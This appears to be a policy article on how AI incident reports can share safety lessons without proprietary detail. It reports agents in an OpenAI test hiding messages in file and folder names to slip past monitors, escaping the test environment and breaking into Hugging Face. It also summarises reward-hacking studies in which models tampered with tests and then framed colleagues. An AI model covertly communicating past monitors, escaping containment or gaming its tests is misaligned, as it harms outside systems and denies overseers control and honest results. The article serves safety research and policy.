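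Some critics would prefer investigators with legal powers, like those who examine air crashes in the United States. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents should be mandatory, and he has asked to co-sponsor a bill that would create a framework for independent oversight. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back. They would still have to keep training methods and raw reasoning from rivals, but they could decide for themselves what to withhold after hearing the company's objections.

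## Ways to state the lesson without the proprietary detail

A company or investigator that withholds details from an incident report has to replace them with something, because other developers learn nothing from a blank. The writer can describe the cause more generally, make the figures less precise, reword a transcript, combine several firms' incidents, reproduce the failure on a model that anyone can download, delay publication, or write separate versions for different readers. Each method still has some drawback for other developers.

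### Naming the kind of cause

The simplest method is to replace the cause with its category, but it is hard to choose how broad the category should be. In May, agents at OpenAI left notes as plain text in files on the shared package service. After OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, the agents put their messages in folder names instead. OpenAI could have described this in broader or narrower terms.

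| Statement | What another laboratory can check | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Agents communicated without permission | Nothing in particular | Nothing |
| Agents left messages for one another on a shared service | Every service that its agents can write to | Almost nothing |
| Agents put messages in the names of folders | Whether its monitors read names as well as file contents | Almost nothing |
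| Agents put messages in folder names on OpenAI's copy of Artifactory | Whether it runs the same product in the same way | One of OpenAI's suppliers |

The third statement is the most useful relative to the proprietary detail it reveals. A laboratory that already scans the contents of shared files could read the second one and conclude that it had nothing to fix. A writer can make a statement more general until it no longer identifies something a reader could inspect, then go back one step.

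Naming only the category of failure works if the writer can guess what other laboratories already check. The category may also be wrong, as when OpenAI first treated an intrusion mainly as a security problem. Readers could have noticed that mistake from a specific account of the facts, but not from the category alone.

### Ratios, ranges and invented examples

The 100-fold fall that OpenAI reported under production settings is hard to use without the rate before or after the change. Publishing the starting rate as a range would solve most of the problem. Suppose a laboratory plans 50,000 runs and expects the same fall. If it knows only the ratio, it cannot tell whether to expect hundreds of attempts or none. If it also knows that between 1% and 10% of runs went out of bounds before the change, it should expect between 5 and 50 attempts afterwards, and it needs monitors that can deal with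 them. A rival would learn the original rate only to within a factor of ten.

A published range can hide a trend. If a rate climbs from 2% to 8% and both figures fall within the range, the developer should also publish the fourfold rise. But the range and the ratio won't keep the exact rates secret if outsiders can measure one rate, for example by testing a product on sale, and use the ratio to calculate the other.

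Details are harder to obscure in text than in numbers. METR and Redwood Research paraphrased the agents' reasoning, which keeps the meaning, but readers have to trust whoever reworded it. To explain how agents in training had passed messages to one another, OpenAI instead made up an example, labelled as hypothetical, in which an agent writes a web address that contains its answer to question 12 and a request for the answer to question 19.

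The invented address shows engineers what kind of thing to search for without revealing a real task or service. But it isn't useful as evidence, because readers cannot tell how closely the real messages resembled it. An engineer who built a monitor around such a tidy example might miss messier real messages. It is better to print the original when it reveals nothing proprietary, as OpenAI did with the note of 12 May.

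### Pooling several firms' incidents

Pooling reports from many companies hides which one had the incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares the best-known example, from aviation, with schemes in other industries. American pilots and other aviation workers can report problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA has no power over airlines and removes the reporters' identities. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

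The American railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim think that AI could go the same way, because developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which may be the details others need to learn from. By contrast, a pilot can report a confusing instruction from a control tower without revealing anything about how the airline makes its money.

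Pooling also needs enough companies and enough incidents. Suppose three companies pool 30 incidents and publish that 18 of them involved a task the agent could not complete as intended. A company that contributed 10 incidents, 8 of them of this kind, can subtract its own figures to find that the other two had 10 out of 20 between them, but it cannot tell how those 10 divide. With only two companies in the pool, the same subtraction would reveal the other's exact figures.

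Minor incidents are better suited to pooling because there are more of them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. The notes that agents left in May would have fitted well into such a pool, but every reader would have recognised the Hugging Face intrusion.

Even a large pool of incident counts leaves out the sequence of events in each incident. It might show that impossible tasks often precede trouble, which is a good reason to look for them, but it would not show that at OpenAI a message board grew for weeks between the two. The companies would also have to agree on what to count, or the one that looked hardest for incidents would appear to have the worst models.

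### Reproducing the failure on a public model

A developer can also keep its own system secret and show the same failure in a model that anyone can examine. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on its real programming training tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests, a pattern called emergent misalignment. Outsiders could not check the finding without Anthropic's training tasks, methods or model.

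In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe this as a "blocker" for their research at AISI. They therefore rebuilt the experiment with public materials. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose training data and methods are public, and two sizes of GPT-OSS, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

The models trained on programming contest problems. The researchers removed the easy ones until Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5% of those left, to encourage cheating. They left three ways to cheat, all copied from Anthropic's design. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, stop before the tests ran, or change the reported results to "passed". Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as setting out the reasoning in the required format.

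The models had to know about the cheats before they could learn to use them. In one version of the experiment, the researchers described the cheats in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that mentioned the cheats, and left the cheats out of the prompt. For comparison, they trained models in the same way on tasks where the cheats did not work.

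They then gave each model six tests of misalignment and averaged the results. They changed the grading because Anthropic's version sometimes counted a small model's confusion or gibberish as bad intent. The table covers the runs with the most misalignment in the first version and all the runs that learned to cheat in the second. One test, which measures how often a model frames a colleague, has its own column.

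| How the model learned of the cheats | Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Prompt | Olmo 7B, with a penalty for changing | 4.3% | 18% | 1.5% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% | 4.1% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 2.2% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
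| Documents | Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Cheating was easy to reproduce. All four models learned it when the prompt described the cheats, and the two Olmo models, but not the two GPT-OSS models, also learned it from the documents alone. The wider misalignment was much less consistent. In the run with the highest average, one test accounts for about five-sixths of the score, and the comparison model had also drifted towards misalignment. The documents alone also made two of the models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model.

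The reproduction also produced a lesson that was not in Anthropic's paper. Some runs penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the runs the researchers compared, models with the penalty still cheated, but their chains of thought more often described an honest attempt at the problem. Developers who monitor reasoning would want to know this, but it rests on very few runs, and Golechha and colleagues do not claim to have established it.

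A second attempt found even less misalignment. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on more varied programming tasks without telling them about any cheats. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS even replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except for one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Both models did become misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour, so they are not simply immune.

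Results also differ between model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After training on some of them, Qwen models cheated more on new ones only if the researchers asked them to, while GPT-OSS models cheated more either way.

These experiments are good evidence that rewarding cheating teaches models to cheat, and any laboratory can now confirm this without seeing Anthropic's tasks. They are much weaker evidence for the broader warning that cheating spreads into sabotage and deceit. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest several explanations for this weaker result, including the missing documents and the variety of their tasks, but they cannot compare their tasks with Anthropic's, which are proprietary. If the broader effect depends on an undisclosed detail of Anthropic's training, other developers need to know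 that detail.

The developer is better placed to settle this, because it can run the private and public versions side by side and report whether they behave alike. Anthropic has already published a copy of one of its test models. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released the data and a model that exploits flaws in its reward while hiding that it does so, so that others could practise detecting it.

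OpenAI could do something similar for the July intrusion. It could give GPT-OSS models impossible tasks and a shared folder, vary their token budgets, and publish how often the models start leaving notes for one another. Other laboratories would get a complete curve with real numbers, and OpenAI would not have to disclose its own budgets. However, the smaller models might never find the folder, and a developer could be tempted to present that result as reassuring.

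### Waiting

If a proprietary detail loses its value over time, a company can publish it later, but the safety lesson may lose value during the delay too. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the first message board. In a conference presentation on 5 August, according to Fortune, the company first told the public that agents had used such a board to carry out the attack. Other laboratories could have been checking their own shared services during those roughly ten weeks.

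| Secret | When rivals stop caring | When other developers need the lesson | Does waiting work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch date | When the product launches | They rarely need it | Yes |
| Flaw in shared software | They have little interest in it | As soon as a fix exists | Yes, if the vendor hears at once |
| A model's score on a test | When their own models beat it | They rarely need it | Yes |
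| Token budget at which trouble begins | When their own budgets pass it | Before their budgets reach it | No |
| Design of a reward | When they find something better | Before they train in a similar way | No |

Capability figures probably go out of date faster than any other detail except launch dates. If capability on cybersecurity tasks doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in May, a year-old figure understates the best current models by a factor of nearly six and would be of little use to a rival.

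Delaying disclosure works poorly for token budgets. Once rivals routinely give their agents more tokens than OpenAI did in July, the number will be useless to them, but they will already have run into whatever problem it would have warned them about. Reward designs and training data may stay valuable for years, since outsiders can't see when they become outdated.

A developer that delays publication should say what it is holding back and when it will publish. Otherwise it can keep postponing without anyone noticing. OpenAI did a weak version of this with its first notice, on 21 July. The company added dated updates at the top, and on 29 July it announced that METR and Redwood Research were working on an assessment, so readers knew that more was coming.

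### Different versions for different readers

The methods so far produce one text for everybody. Kolt and colleagues propose "differential disclosure," which sorts information into categories, some of which only governments would see.

Some refinements make the plan easier for companies to accept. A company can send its most dangerous findings to only some government bodies. Developers and experts may receive a version without the company's name, while governments with good enough security receive the full one. Companies might also pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

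The categories are hard to apply to real incidents. Kolt and colleagues include reward functions among the details to share only with governments. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have told other developers that users' ratings had contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. A flaw in software like Artifactory fits two categories, because a list of known weaknesses in a developer's tools goes to governments, while an incident in which a model discovers a new weakness also goes to other developers.

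The Frontier Model Forum's agreement avoids some of this by starting from a short list of subjects. The six participating members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's May 2026 brief. They may share information about flaws that could compromise a model, threats from people trying to steal or tamper with one, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

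The intrusion would fall within the third kind, since the Forum's examples include offensive cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. The causes are harder to place. An impossible training task could count as a flaw that compromises a model's "intended functionality", but the Forum's examples of flaws are attacks by outsiders, such as jailbreaks and poisoned data, so a cautious lawyer might advise a member not to share how its own training went wrong.

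The Forum says voluntary sharing is the better channel for near misses and early warning signs, which are usually too minor for formal reports to a government. It published this advice on 12 May 2026, the day an agent at OpenAI left the first note for other agents. The advice fits that event well, but a company can share only what the responsible people know, and in early July the leaders handling OpenAI's incidents still didn't know about the message board.

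The agreement is also limited to members, so a warning shared under it does not currently reach xAI or Chinese developers such as Z.ai, though the Forum wants to include more companies. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but its brief gives no examples, so outsiders cannot verify this.

### What reporting laws require

Companies have less freedom when a law specifies what a report must contain. In slides for a workshop in May, the Forum said it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. In its brief, the Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a voluntary scheme can trigger a legal duty to report.

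California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a report of a critical safety incident to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer normally has 15 days from discovering the incident to send the report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but must alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

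Whether the intrusion met the law's definition is doubtful, but it is easy to imagine the statement:

> Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment through a flaw in shared software and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

An official who read this would know that something serious had happened and whom to call. Another laboratory would learn to check its isolation, but not why the agents tried to get out. Adding one sentence would make a large difference: "Most of the tasks that the agents discussed were ones no model had ever solved." The statement would still be short and plain and would reveal no training method.

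A short statement can provide a usable lesson if it includes the cause of the incident. The law does not require the cause, and the developer may not know it by the 15-day deadline. A report on the intrusion would have been due around 4 August, three weeks before OpenAI published its full explanation. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents in anonymous, combined form, but it can hardly include causes that companies left out of their reports.

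SB 53 is stricter about redactions in the safety frameworks and new-model reports that developers must also publish. Developers may remove text from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years.

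OpenAI's August report was voluntary, so these rules did not apply to it or to the outside investigation, but they would still be a good model. Under a rule like California's, OpenAI would have had to describe the kind of information it removed each time from the investigators' report, such as "the number of tokens each agent could use". Readers could then have better judged whether a general description could replace the removed detail. An official or a court could also have compared the public text with the original later.

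The European Union asks for much more about causes. Companies may sign its code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to a summary of the code's safety chapter by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, signatories promise to report a serious incident's timeline, the harm, who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective measures and an analysis of the root cause.

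The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates follow every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. Companies must keep the records for at least five years. This schedule partly addresses the Forum's complaint that short deadlines produce unreliable analysis, because a company can correct its first explanation. Anthropic needed that chance after its quick report on its misconfigured tests in July.

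| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 2 to 15 days |
| What happened | A short and plain statement | A timeline and chain of events |
| Cause | Not required | Root cause analysis |
| Later reports | None required | Every four weeks, then a final report |

A report to the EU could contain everything another laboratory needs, but the laboratory would still depend on officials to pass it on. Officials who can also punish may struggle to get candid accounts. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both hold companies responsible and help an industry learn, because fear of penalties discourages the openness that learning requires.

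### One passage in three versions

OpenAI's passage on persistence shows what separate versions would involve. It combines the 198 unsolved tasks with the effect of larger token budgets. In the versions below, letters stand for figures that OpenAI has not published.

For a regulator:

> In OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, each agent had between A and B tokens. The largest budget in any OpenAI product is C tokens. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and Annex 1 lists them. Of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, 93% were among these 198. The share of agents that used the board rose from D% at A tokens to E% at B tokens. Annex 2 describes how OpenAI trained the main model to persist.

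For other developers:

> Before a long test, developers should look for tasks that none of their models has ever solved. In OpenAI's test, each such task was more than 40 times as likely to come up on an unauthorised message board as a task that some model had solved. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist. Agents with larger budgets used the board more, and its use became common at about F times the length of a typical successful attempt. Developers should review any run that goes past that length and give agents an approved way to report a broken task.

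For the public:

> In July, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had set them some tasks that were probably impossible and given some agents far longer to try than its products allow. Agents began to exchange messages through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and they worked together to get out of the test environment. One of the two models involved is on sale with safeguards, which OpenAI had switched off for the test. OpenAI now monitors agents' reasoning during tests like these and has closed off more of their routes to the internet.

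| Version | What it leaves out | What its readers can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Advice on what to do | Use it as a checklist for other laboratories, unless officials write one |
| Other developers | Budgets, the number of unsolved tasks, the training method | Check the ratio, or tell how many impossible tasks are enough to cause trouble |
| Public | Nearly all the figures, and the training for persistence | Judge how much each cause contributed |

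The developers' version is the hardest to write. Because it mentions the training for persistence, it would have to be shared under an agreement like the Forum's. But it gives advice that OpenAI's published passage does not, so a reader could act on it the same day.

The public version is easier to write, but the plainer summary OpenAI published on 26 August repeats the comparison of scale with GPT-5.6 Sol, which general readers do not need.

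Separate versions also make it possible to tell each audience a slightly different story. To guard against this, the regulator could receive all three and check that the shorter ones do not contradict the full one. The public version should also mention that a fuller account exists and who has it, so that readers know whom to ask if the story later changes.
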